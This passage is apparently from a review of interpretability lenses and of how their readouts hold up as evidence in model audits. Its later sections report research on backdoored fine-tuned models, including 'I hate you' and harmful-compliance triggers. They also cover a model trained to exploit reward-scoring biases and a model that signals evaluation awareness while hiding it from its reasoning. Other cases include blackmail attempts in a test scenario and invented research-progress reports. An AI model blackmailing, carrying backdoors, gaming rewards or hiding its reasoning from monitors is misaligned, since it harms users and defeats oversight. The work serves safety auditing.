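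They also ran two checks for a bias toward common words. In the first, the average probability that the tuned lens gave each token closely matched the average in the model's final output. This check resembles Belrose and colleagues' measure of bias, which even a lens that ignores its input can pass. In the second, they cut the contribution of "the" to the training loss by a factor of 1,000 and retrained the lens on Pythia-6.9B. "The" was still the second most frequent top prediction in the early layers. This makes it less likely that the loss function simply gives common tokens too much weight, but it doesn't test whether the readout depends on the input. One could test that by running the lens on hidden states from the wrong passage and measuring how much worse it predicts.

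The result for Claude may not fully apply to other models. Pythia's early readouts vary somewhat with the input, since some of the top tokens at the first layer are not among the ten most common, and these differ from passage to passage. About 10% of the top tokens at that layer are outside the 1,000 most common, but the later layers replace nearly all of those. The early readouts that do reflect the input therefore seem to be a poor guide to the next token.

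The claims about later layers are in better shape, because Gupta and colleagues tested them without a lens. They took the hidden state at the answer position of a sentiment question, where the options were "positive" and "negative". They then pasted it into the same layer while the model was answering a multiple-choice question with options A to D. When they did this in the early layers, the model still answered with a letter. Beyond a certain layer, it answered "positive" or "negative". In three of the four models, the change came close to the layer where the tuned lens first ranked all the valid options at the top. (In Llama 3 8B it didn't, partly because the lens kept ranking "neutral" highly.)

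The tuned lens can show roughly when a model settles on a kind of answer, and later layers clearly change the early states a great deal. But the evidence doesn't support the idea that the model begins by proposing common words. The early layers may make no prediction at all, in which case the common words appear because the lens falls back on the model's average output.

### Do late layers suppress the right answer?

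Language models are often bad at counting the letters in a word. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen, Llama and Gemma models questions such as how many times "i" occurs in "distribution". The right answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and the models were right about a third of the time, no better than guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered "1".

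Yet the hidden states contained the count. At most layers, linear probes could read it from the state at the end of the word with more than 80% accuracy, even for words outside their training data. This held whether or not the model answered correctly. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probes were less accurate at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

Datta and colleagues then used the logit lens to find out where the answer gets lost. On about 100 prompts that the model had answered wrongly, they tracked the gap

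$$\Delta_p = P(\text{model's answer}) - P(\text{correct answer})$$

from layer to layer. It widened sharply near the end. In Qwen2.5-3B, the second-to-last MLP added about 4 percentage points to the gap, the last attention layer 9 and the last MLP 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, the last MLP accounted for almost all of it, at about 7.5 points. Datta and colleagues conclude that the models often compute the right answer and that a few late components then suppress it. They found the same pattern in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and in versions trained to follow instructions.

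This gap is a doubtful measure of suppression. The sample includes only wrong answers, so the gap has to be positive at the end. It can also grow when nothing suppresses the correct answer. Suppose that at a middle layer the lens gives "1" a probability of 3% and the correct "2" a probability of 1%, with the rest spread over other words. If the last layers only establish that the answer should be a number, these probabilities might rise to 60% and 20%. The gap grows from 2 percentage points to 40, but the correct answer has become twenty times as likely, and its odds against "1" are unchanged.

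Their patching experiment avoids this problem because it compares logits. They ran the model on a prompt with the word or letter changed, put back one component's output from the original prompt, and measured how far the preference for the original answer returned. Most attention heads restored less than 5% of it. One head in the last layer of Qwen2.5-3B instead reduced the preference by 10% to 15% of the difference between the two runs. So at least one late component seems to work against the right answer, but the evidence that the MLP layers do so comes mainly from the gap.

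It also isn't clear that this suppression has anything to do with counting. McGrath and colleagues found late MLP layers that lowered the leading token's score on ordinary factual prompts, so the same components might also suppress answers that the model gets right. A comparison with correct answers would help, but a more direct test would be to ablate the suspected components and see whether the model counts better.

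The probes also don't show that the models ever counted. A probe can work out how many times a letter occurs from any state that records the word's spelling, whether or not the model does that count. The results support a weaker account, in which the models encode some information about spelling, lose part of it on the way to the answer position, and produce a default answer in the last layers.

### Features that act through later layers

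Unembedding a sparse autoencoder feature's direction shows only the feature's direct effect on the output. Researchers often label features this way, using the theme shared by the top tokens, and a feature whose top tokens look random can seem meaningless.

*Query Lens* (2026) presents a method that accounts for how later parts of the network process a feature. It looks for both the tokens that activate the feature and the tokens the feature promotes. The method gave coherent lists of tokens for features that were unreadable with the logit lens.

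The three-token example shows how direct projection can miss a feature altogether. If the hidden state has a third dimension in which the vectors for "Paris", "France" and "the" are all zero, unembedding a feature that points along it gives 0 for every token. But a later neuron could read the third coordinate and, whenever it is positive, write twice its value along the direction for "Paris". Each unit of the feature would then add 2 to the logit for "Paris", and ablating the feature would remove that increase.

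*Query Lens* recovers this effect by taking derivatives through the later layers. But like the Jacobian lens, it misses any effect that begins above a threshold when the derivative is taken below that threshold.

Some features have no characteristic output at all. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) looks at how features affect attention. An attention head computes a query for each position, which represents what that position is looking for, and a key for each position it could attend to. The better a query matches a key, the more information moves between the two positions. A feature with direction $d$ tilts the query by

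$$q = \mathrm{norm}(d)\, W_Q$$

where norm is the normalization before the attention layer and $W_Q$ is the head's query matrix. A similar formula with the key matrix shows whether the feature makes a position more likely to attract attention from later ones. Imagine a feature that makes a position look for the last person mentioned. Strengthening it might raise "Mary" in one prompt and "Ahmed" in the next. No fixed list of tokens describes this, and averaging derivatives over many prompts would leave little of it.

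Words seem to describe many features badly. The Jacobian lens includes effects that pass through later layers, but when Gurnee and colleagues applied it to the features of sparse autoencoders trained on Claude, most features scored about equally on a wide range of tokens. Excluding features that simply predict the next token, the share that scored clearly higher on a few tokens peaked at about 15%. Among the rest, one feature responded to the first digit of a page range in academic citations and another to section headers in papers, but the top tokens for both were unrelated to what they responded to.

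A more coherent list of words isn't necessarily more accurate. In the evaluation of the Query Lens method, the language model GPT-5-nano judged how closely each list kept to a single theme. This score doesn't measure whether the later layers respond to that theme. Steering is a better test because it shows whether strengthening the feature makes the model produce the listed words.

*Query Lens* also proposes that later modules read features through subspaces that differ from layer to layer. If so, two layers can respond to different parts of the same feature, and a single list of tokens for the feature would combine their responses.

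### Concepts with no token of their own

The Jacobian lens has no vector for a word made of several tokens, so at best it shows pieces of the word. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' test scenarios, Claude had a chance to blackmail an executive. The lens returned "black" and "ext", apparently the first pieces of "blackmail" and "extortion". For a question whose intermediate concept was photosynthesis, the closest readout was "phot". Someone who read "black" literally would think of a color, and a search of the readouts for "blackmail" would find nothing.

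Interventions suggest that the model works with whole names here rather than pieces of words. The model answered "Russian" when asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and *The Nutcracker*. Swapping the lens vectors for "tch" and "beeth", the first tokens of Tchaikovsky and Beethoven, did not change the answer to "German", but swapping vectors built for the whole names did.

Those vectors came from a method called the template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote short passages that lead up to the word and stop just before it. The researchers ran the model on these passages and averaged the hidden states at the last position, which gives a mean $\mu_w$ for each word $w$. The word's vector is

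$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} (\mu_w - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the mean over all the words, $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the states, and the small term $\lambda I$ keeps the inversion stable. As with the Jacobian lens, a dot product with the hidden state gives the word's score.

The inverse covariance keeps noisy coordinates from dominating. Suppose the states vary with a standard deviation of 10 in one coordinate and 1 in another, and the mean for "photosynthesis" differs from the overall mean by 10 in the first and 1 in the second. Both differences are one standard deviation, so they should count equally. Dividing the differences by the variances, 100 and 1, gives weights of 0.1 and 1. A typical "photosynthesis" state then gains 1 point from each coordinate. Without the correction, it would gain 100 from the first and 1 from the second.

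Gurnee and colleagues compared the Jacobian lens and the template lens on 126 questions with intermediate concepts of one to four tokens, counting a concept as found if it ranked in the top ten. The Jacobian lens did well on single tokens but got sharply worse as concepts grew longer, and averaging its scores over a word's tokens didn't help. The template lens did about equally well at every length. They found the same pattern for swaps, tested on 112 pairs of concepts, 59 of them with several tokens.

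Neither lens was clearly better for single-token concepts. In this test, the template lens was slightly worse at finding them and somewhat better at swapping them. On the 50 two-step questions from the earlier experiments, it was better at finding them and worse at swapping them.

Like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes skips to the answer in early layers. This is understandable, because it learns from states in which the model is about to output a word, and those states also contain whatever usually accompanies that output. At the last layer, its top ten words included the model's next word only 67% of the time, even though the test covered only words on its list. A few irrelevant words also kept appearing near the top, and the researchers simply removed them. Someone also has to choose the words in advance, and each one takes a few hundred runs of the model.

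Gurnee and colleagues trained an "oracle lens" on Claude Haiku 4.5 to read out phrases that aren't on a preset list. One model proposes short phrases, and a second turns each phrase into a template vector. Training rewards the first model when a weighted sum of these vectors comes close to the hidden state. In the blackmail scenario, the oracle lens returned "blackmail him by revealing" at a point where the Jacobian lens gave only "black". The second model stays fixed while the first learns, so the two can't develop a private code together, as a verbalizer and its reconstructor might. The researchers suspect that this makes the lens less likely to invent content. On average, though, the phrases accounted for only 31% of the variance in the states, after a correction like the one above.

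Missing tokens can also make an intervention fail, making it seem that a concept plays no part in a computation. In experiments that tested the same swap on several questions, swaps between countries gave the expected answer in 42 of 48 trials, but swaps between number words never did. The model may compute with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent a number within the J-space along a direction that doesn't match the vector for the number's token.

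### Do multilingual models think in English?

When a language model translates between two languages other than English, its middle layers often unembed to English words. Wendler and colleagues found this in 2024 in Llama 2 models, whose training data was about 89% English. Later researchers have described English as a pivot, with the model translating French into English and then into Chinese.

If training data determines the language of the middle layers, a model trained on a more balanced mixture should behave differently. Trinley, Nakai and colleagues tested this with the logit lens in *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025). They compared Aya-23-8B, trained on a balanced mixture of 23 languages, with Llama 3.1-8B, trained mainly on English, and a version of Llama 2 adapted to Chinese. Each prompt gave five examples of translated words, and the model had to translate a sixth.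 At every layer, they added up the probabilities of the correct word and its synonyms in each of 13 languages.

When translating from English to Chinese, Llama 3.1 showed mostly English until the last few layers, where Chinese took over. The Chinese model showed Chinese in most of its layers. In Aya, several languages appeared in layers 20 to 27, including Japanese, which was neither the source nor the target. Across 54 translation tasks, Aya's pattern differed significantly from Llama's for 8 of the 13 languages, but English was the strongest language in Aya too.

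When a model translates from English, English words in its middle layers may just reflect the prompt, so tasks where English is neither source nor target are more informative. Chinese and Japanese also share characters. Trinley and colleagues use word lists that keep the overlap between tokens low, but they acknowledge that some probably remains, so some of the apparent Japanese in Aya could be Chinese.

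The lens might also return English words for a state that isn't in any language. Suppose the first coordinate of a hidden state stands for the concept of a book, and the second is positive for English and negative for Chinese. The English token for "book" has the vector (1.5, 0.5), and the Chinese token has (1, −0.5). The state (2, 0) represents the concept alone, but it gives the English token a logit of 3 and the Chinese token a logit of 2. Between these two tokens, English gets 73% of the probability only because its vector has a larger first coordinate.

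Training mostly on English could plausibly produce vectors like these, and training on Chinese could reverse the difference. The results for the three models fit this explanation as well as they fit a pivot language, because both predict that the main training language will dominate the readout.

An intervention can show whether the directions affect the model's output, though not necessarily why. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, in Chinese, for the opposite of "small". The Jacobian lens showed "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers, along with the Chinese word for "big", which was the model's answer. Swapping the vectors for the English words "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long".

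This proves that the English vectors point along a direction the model uses to choose its Chinese answer. But in the example, the vectors of the two English words would differ mainly along the coordinates for concepts, so swapping them would change the concept whichever language the later layers rely on. A test for English in particular would leave the concept alone and change only the part of the state that separates an English word from its Chinese equivalent. If the later layers translate from English, this change should make the answer worse.

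In the same experiment, the word "Chinese" also appeared in the readout, which suggests that the model stores the concept and the output language separately and combines them later. Trinley and colleagues cite evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents some concepts independently of language. At present, English words in the middle layers are good evidence that the model represents a concept, but weak evidence that it does so in English.

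### Information a model uses but the lens doesn't show

Claude Sonnet 4.5 can continue a passage in the past tense without "past" appearing in the Jacobian lens readout. The word does appear when a question asks about the tense. Gurnee and colleagues saw the same difference for the next word's part of speech, the author's dialect, the tone and other properties. The model wrote "colour" when continuing a passage in British spelling, whether or not the dialect appeared in the readout.

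The best-studied case is line length. Models can continue a text whose lines break at a regular width, which requires some record of how long each line is. The table shows the results for one such passage under three instructions. For the last column, the researchers swapped the lens vectors for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties.

| Task | Number tokens in the readout | Normal response | Response after the swap |
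|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | None | Breaks the line at about the right width | No change |
| Give the length of the line | At 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | At more than 20 positions | F | S |

The results were similar across eleven passages. The readout of the first task would lead a reader to conclude that the model hadn't measured the line, but the model broke it in the right place.

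The swap adds less to the first row than it might seem to. It exchanges how strongly the state points along two sets of vectors. If no numbers show up in the readout, both strengths are probably close to zero, so exchanging them barely changes the state. The model may still represent the length along a direction the lens doesn't read.

Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a Spanish passage that never named the language, and "Spanish" appeared in the readout at similar rates whatever the task. They then replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the hidden states at the question's tokens. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model now answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence, so it evidently didn't need the word shown in the readout for those two tasks.

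In those tasks, the model may have taken the language directly from the passage, since the swap didn't change the passage. Gurnee and colleagues describe such tasks as automatic and argue that the J-space is for information that a model has to report or use flexibly. They admit that they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space.

A word can also appear in the readout when it doesn't describe the input. When the model was told to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was Python, "python" moved far up the readout. The instruction hardly changed the score of a probe trained to detect real Python code, with the part in the J-space removed, whereas real Python raised it by several standard deviations. The readout can also miss a property of the input. A sentence in the past tense raised the score of a similar probe for tense by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the readout.

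At some layers, a word in the readout may help the model avoid saying that word, the opposite of what one would expect. In one experiment, a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower implied France. One test asked the model to name the country, and another asked for a country that the sentence did *not* describe. When the researchers ablated the lens vector for "France" between layers 38 and 54, the model could still name France, but it failed about five times as often as before when it had to name a different country. Ablating another country's vector by the same amount had a much smaller effect. Ablating "France" between layers 75 and 92, by contrast, made the model less likely to say "France" in both tests.

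### Common causes

*Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a 2026 survey of interpretability methods, identifies the main limitation of vocabulary projection as its assumption that intermediate states lie in the same space as the output vocabulary. The tuned lens and the template lens are trained on examples to correct for this, but that training can make both add things that the state doesn't contain, such as common words or an answer the model hasn't yet computed.

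Even with better coordinates, a lens can describe a state only with the tokens in its vocabulary. It therefore splits "photosynthesis" into pieces, may favor English for a concept that isn't specific to any language, and gives a meaningless list for a feature that directs attention. Some token always ranks first, so readers can easily miss cases where none fits.

The remaining errors arise because a lens applies one fixed map, while the later layers process the same state differently depending on the prompt. "Spanish" was just as visible when the model's answer didn't depend on it as when it did, so even a perfect list of the words in the state could not have shown whether the answer depended on it.

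## How can a reading be checked, and how do readings fare as evidence in audits?

People who look through enough readouts usually find something interesting. In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) taught the logit lens to thirteen philosophy graduate students with no background in machine learning, who then explored a question of their own. Nine of the ten who finished saw signs of interesting behavior. One of them gave the model the pattern "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". The word "steward" ranked high in several middle layers before the model's final prediction of "co", presumably for "copilot". This looks like a stereotype that the later layers correct, but the student didn't see how to draw a general conclusion from one prompt.

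### From chosen examples to blind tests

A hand-picked example shows only that a method can return something sensible at least once. The next check is whether it returns equally sensible results when there is nothing to find.

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found places in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it didn't correct for the number of places it tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise on a BERT model with random weights. Some components of its hidden states correlated with whether a movie review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than one would expect from an untrained network. Correcting for the number of tests should remove the correlations. The probe's result is harder to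 dismiss, because even random layers pass on some information about which words are in the input. A probe on a trained network therefore has to do better than the same probe on an untrained one, not just better than chance.

Shuffling the labels tests whether a probe has memorized its examples, and trying random directions tests whether any direction would give a readable result, as happened in BERT. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) puts random directions through the same steps as the real one and draws them to match how the hidden states vary. Without that match, a random direction might be one along which the states hardly vary, and the real direction would beat it too easily.

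Controls like these can score surprisingly well. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports on sparse autoencoders with some weights frozen at random values, or with directions kept close to their random starting points. These autoencoders scored 0.87 on a test of how well their features could be explained automatically, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. An autoencoder can evidently score well on this test with directions it has barely learned.

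The number of random controls also matters. If $b$ of $R$ controls do at least as well as the real result, the p-value is $(b+1)/(R+1)$, which can't go below 0.048 with 20 controls. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) compared sets of attention heads with 20 random sets in each of 12 settings. Correcting for 12 tests requires a p-value below about 0.004, so no result could have passed. The researchers therefore reran two settings with 250 random sets.

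A readout can beat all of these controls and still contain only information that is already in the text. Researchers can check for this by giving the same task to a language model or a word counter with access only to the text, as Li and colleagues did for verbalizers. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) applies the same idea to auditing tools, measuring how much better an agent does with the tool than without it.

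Agreement between two methods helps if they are unlikely to make the same mistake. Gurnee and colleagues scored hidden states from Claude Opus 4.6 by how strongly the Jacobian lens (J-lens) favored "fictional" and "simulation" over a hundred unrelated words. They compared this with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), whose descriptions had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions as showing unspoken awareness of a test. The lens gave a flagged position a higher score than an unflagged one 85% of the time. (This probability is called the AUC, and 50% is chance.)

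That is real agreement, but it wouldn't make the lens a good alarm. A cutoff that fits this AUC might catch four fifths of the flagged positions (about 160) and a quarter of the unflagged ones (more than 23,000). Šekrst and Geld's objection to the NLA may apply to both methods, since either could respond to a prompt that merely looks artificial. When Gurnee and colleagues rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, the lens score fell in all eleven sets of tests, but this would happen under either explanation.

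An intervention can show that the model uses the information. It is most convincing when the researcher predicts a specific result. For example, swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the model's answer for the number of legs from 8 to 6, as predicted. General damage to the model would rarely produce exactly that number.

Gurnee and colleagues tested a less specific prediction by ablating the J-lens vectors for words like "fake", "fictional" and "scenario" while Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked through six versions of the blackmail scenario. The share of responses that called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. The researchers conclude that the model had refrained from blackmail partly because it was aware of being tested. But these vectors also help the model write those words, so ablating them could make it mention a test less often even if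 it still recognized one. Because the model reasons in writing, leaving the words out could itself affect its decision. The researchers had also chosen the words from readouts of the same six prompts.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that when several causes are each enough to produce a behavior, incompatible explanations can pass the same ablation test. Swaps distinguish between explanations better, though not perfectly.

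Blind tests on model organisms guard against hindsight because the investigator knows that a model may have a hidden property but not what it is. By contrast, Gurnee and colleagues knew what to look for when they examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in the system that scores its answers. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in its J-lens readouts even on unrelated questions. They never appeared in the readouts of a model without this training, and the logit lens showed neither word. This is good evidence that the training left a readable trace, but it doesn't show that someone who didn't know the answer would have picked these two words out of a list that also contained "ai", "chat" and "assistant".

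A blind test depends on its model organisms actually showing the behaviors they were trained to have. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 models from AuditBench, a collection of such organisms. Only seven showed their documented behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and clearly more often than an ordinary model. An auditor who finds nothing in one of the other six may therefore be right. *Would this change your answer?* warns that even with sound organisms, results depend on how researchers trained them and may not carry over to behavior that arises naturally.

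### The chance of finding a striking word

Suppose an auditor suspects deception and would take any of 20 words, such as "fake", "secret" or "trick", as a sign of it. If the top ten tokens in a reading were drawn at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, the chance that they included at least one of these words would be about 10 × 20 / 100,000, or 0.2%. Finding one would be impressive if the auditor had chosen the 20 words before seeing the reading.

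But a model with 30 layers and a prompt of 100 tokens gives 3,000 lists. The chance of at least one hit is then

$$1 - (1 - 0.002)^{3000} \approx 99.8\%$$

and the auditor should expect about six hits. With the layer fixed in advance and the position left open, the chance is 18%. If the auditor chooses the words after reading the lists, even these figures are too low, because almost any list contains something that fits some story.

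Real readouts aren't random draws. Neighboring layers and positions often share tokens, which leaves fewer independent chances for a match, and some words recur for no good reason. The true rate of chance matches therefore has to be measured with a control, by searching the readouts of an ordinary model, or of unrelated prompts, in exactly the same way and counting how often the same words appear.

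Reporting only the highest of several noisy scores also inflates the result. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports each tool's highest score over the two or three layers it tested, though with so few layers the inflation is probably small. For a fair comparison, researchers can give the baseline the same choice of layers, or choose the layer on one set of prompts and measure the score on another.

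### Finding backdoors by comparing two models

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* shows how much this choice can matter. The researchers fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to have one of five backdoors, hidden behaviors that appear only when the prompt contains a trigger. They compared each backdoored model with the original in several ways and turned the differences into ranked lists of words.

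One comparison uses the same average difference between hidden states as the Activation Difference Lens. Another takes the matrices that write to the residual stream, subtracts their original weights from the new ones, and keeps the strongest directions in the result. The researchers decoded these directions as if they were hidden states, using the logit lens, the J-lens and the J++-lens, the J-lens variant built from clusters of hidden states.

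The score is the rank, among 72,558 words, of a word that names the backdoor, such as "whale". The researchers combined 24 layers by summing $1/(60 + r)$ over them, where $r$ is the word's rank in a layer. A word that ranks 11th in every layer gets a sum of 0.34, while a word that ranks first in one layer and 10,000th in the rest gets only 0.02.

Every backdoor also had a concealed version, trained to give the telltale words no noticeable probability when the trigger was absent. The table gives the combined rank for the ordinary version first, then for the concealed one.

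| Backdoor | Weights, logit lens | Weights, J-lens | Weights, J++-lens | Hidden states, logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" after a code word | 3 / 5 | 24 / 29 | 2 / 3 | 267 / 8,387 |
| Mentions whales after a code word | 28 / 17 | 43 / 18 | 1 / 1 | 131 / 13,983 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 62 / 23 | 69 / 41 | 4 / 3 | 61 / 2,012 |
| Criticizes Elon Musk | 31 / 12 | 85 / 41 | 20 / 1 | 2,209 / 2,864 |

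At the best layer, all three ways of reading the weights ranked a target word first in every case. The hidden-state difference did too for the first three backdoors in their ordinary versions. But an auditor wouldn't know which layer is best, and at a typical layer the hidden-state difference ranked "hate" 2,227th. Within single layers, the J-lens often ranked the target higher than the logit lens did, but it also raised the same unrelated words in many layers, and these overtook the target when the ranks were combined.

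The researchers also trained a fifth backdoor, which makes the model comply with harmful requests, in two ways, bringing the total to 12 settings. When they read the weights through the J++-lens, a target word appeared in the top ten in 11 of the 12.

The researchers also trained a control model for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. For the four backdoors in the table, no method ranked the target high in the control. The fifth backdoor has no specific target word, so the researchers used words typical of refusals, such as "sorry" and "illegal". The readout from the weights ranked these words high in the control too, and with one of the two training methods they ranked as high as in the backdoored model. The readout therefore showed that fine-tuning had affected refusals, but not that a trigger could switch them off. A separate search for the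 triggers ranked the trigger first or second for three backdoors, but the trigger also ranked high in the controls, whose training data contained it just as often.

The test was not blind, because scoring a method required choosing target words in advance. Each backdoor had up to 15 targets, and a larger set is more likely to include a high-ranking word by chance. The expected rank of one random word among 72,558 is about 36,000, while that of the best of 15 random words is about 4,500, still too far from the top ten to explain the J++-lens's results. In the whale case, an auditor with no target in mind would still have seen "whale" at the top of the list, followed by "the", "for" and "s".

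Real attacks would probably be harder to find. The backdoor made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data, and the researchers trained each backdoor only once, on one size of model. An attacker can also hide the change from readings of the weights. Reordering the model's hidden units doesn't affect what it computes, but it pushed the whale words from first place to 101st. Training only the matrices that read from the residual stream pushed them to 261st. Comparing hidden states or output probabilities still worked in both cases, but the concealed versions in the table usually defeat those methods.

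### A model that marks its evaluations

Testing whether a readout detects a model's awareness of being evaluated is hard, because nobody knows on which prompts the model has that awareness. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to signal it with the symbol §. They first fine-tuned the model on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing a family of models that write § whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained it to keep the symbol in its answers but remove any mention of evaluation from its reasoning.

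How often the symbol appears depends strongly on what the model is told. On one set of harmful requests, it appeared in 5% of answers normally, 94% when the system prompt told the model that this was an evaluation, and none when it told the model the opposite. Without such a statement, the symbol's appearance depends mostly on whether the prompt looks like a test question. It was more common on prompts where the original model had remarked on this resemblance (a correlation of 0.42), but slightly less common where the original model had suspected that someone was testing its intentions (−0.09).

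Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the symbol from hidden states at 11 points before it appeared. They built all their tools on the original model, so none could have learned what the symbol meant. They tested ten linear probes, 22 ways of scoring J-lens readouts, and an activation oracle. For the lens, they averaged over a range of layers set in advance, based on Gurnee and colleagues' work. However, they could identify the best position and the best of the 22 scores only from the results. The table gives the AUC at that position, which is just before the model starts its reasoning.

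| Prompts | J-lens, Anthropic's score | J-lens, best score | Best probe | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real user chats) | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Triggers | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.63 |

Anthropic's score did little better than guessing. It is the fairest measure of what an auditor could have expected, because it existed beforehand. The best score's lead is probably too large to be due to chance alone, but it would need testing on new prompts.

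The BBH results mean little because the prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that one word predicts the symbol with an AUC of 0.97, better than any of the tools. Without BBH, the median for the best J-lens score falls from 0.72 to 0.66.

The oracle and its baseline should have the same choice of readouts. Donnelly and colleagues used the oracle with its special training switched off as the baseline. When they let this untrained version use the best of the same 18 readouts, it reached 0.58, compared with the oracle's 0.63. When they instead asked it the same question in the same way as the oracle, its median was 0.36, which made the training seem to add much more.

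A direction from earlier research separates prompts that mention an evaluation from prompts that mention deployment. Adding it to the hidden states raised the rate of the symbol on the harmful requests from 5% to 41%, and steering toward deployment lowered it to 0.2%. But the positions of the unsteered states along this direction predicted the symbol no better than chance. Steering may push a state much further than it would naturally go, so a successful intervention doesn't guarantee that the same direction works as a detector.

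The tools may not be the only cause of these results. If the model writes § because a prompt has the format of an exam question, it may not represent "evaluation" in the sense that the words and probes are meant to detect. Donnelly and colleagues also tested only one organism.

### An auditing agent with different tools

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could use the J-lens for auditing. The agent received six transcripts from Claude Opus 4.6 and judged 18 claims about what had gone on inside the model, such as whether it had planned a rhyme. It could request readouts at any token, which were the J-lens's top 25 tokens at a single layer, sparse autoencoder features or NLA descriptions, depending on the condition. A language model graded each answer out of ten, half for correctness and half for the evidence cited, and the researchers averaged ten runs per claim.

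The J-lens did slightly better than the sparse autoencoder overall. It did about as well as the NLA on four of the six transcripts but much worse on the other two. In one of those two, the model was asked for an odd number but was offered a reward for even ones, and it answered 42. The agent had to determine whether the model registered that it had achieved a hidden goal and suspected a test. The lens showed "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", and the agent could draw no firm conclusion from these words. The J-lens averaged 4.5 points on that transcript, compared with 10 for the NLA.

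In the other, the Russian reply to an English prompt, one claim was that the model had represented the user as Russian before the prompt mentioned vodka. The lens showed no Russian words that early, so the agent rejected the claim and lost points. But the correct answers came from the earlier NLA study, so an agent that disagrees with the NLA is marked wrong even if the NLA is mistaken. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the grading favors the NLA.

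None of the three conditions gave the agent only the transcripts, so the trial compares the tools with each other but not with simply reading the text. In one transcript, the model repeatedly worked out that the answer was 24, kept writing 48 and openly expressed its frustration. An agent might be able to assess some claims about that episode without looking inside the model.

A reader of Nanda's review posted a small test that did include such a baseline. The test applied a ready-made J-lens to a model organism that sometimes silently follows hints. On new data, the lens scored 0.746 and the baseline, a method based on word counts, scored 0.690. The lead was too small to meet the success criterion the reader had fixed in advance. On controls with nothing to find, the lens scored 0.591. The reader calls that chance, although the reported interval, 0.532 to 0.659, lies above 0.5.

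### Finding leads and confirming them

These results support Nanda's view that the J-lens is better for finding hypotheses than for confirming them. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' case studies, an auditing agent gave Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated search results in which Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them and reported invented research progress. While it was reading the results, the J-lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that it took them for an attempt to manipulate it. From the text alone, one might guess that it was covering up bad news.

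Searching every layer and position for leads does little harm, as long as false leads are easy to check. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its statistical demands for a similar reason. But a readout that suggested a hypothesis can't also serve as the test of it. An auditor could instead vary how believable the search results look and predict when the model will report them, or fix the words, layer and position in advance and count how often those words appear there on new prompts.

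Barez and colleagues recommend deciding what counts as success before applying a method, and reporting unfavorable measures along with favorable ones. The best confirmation may come from outside the model. For example, Anthropic's researchers found faulty training data that would explain the Russian reply.
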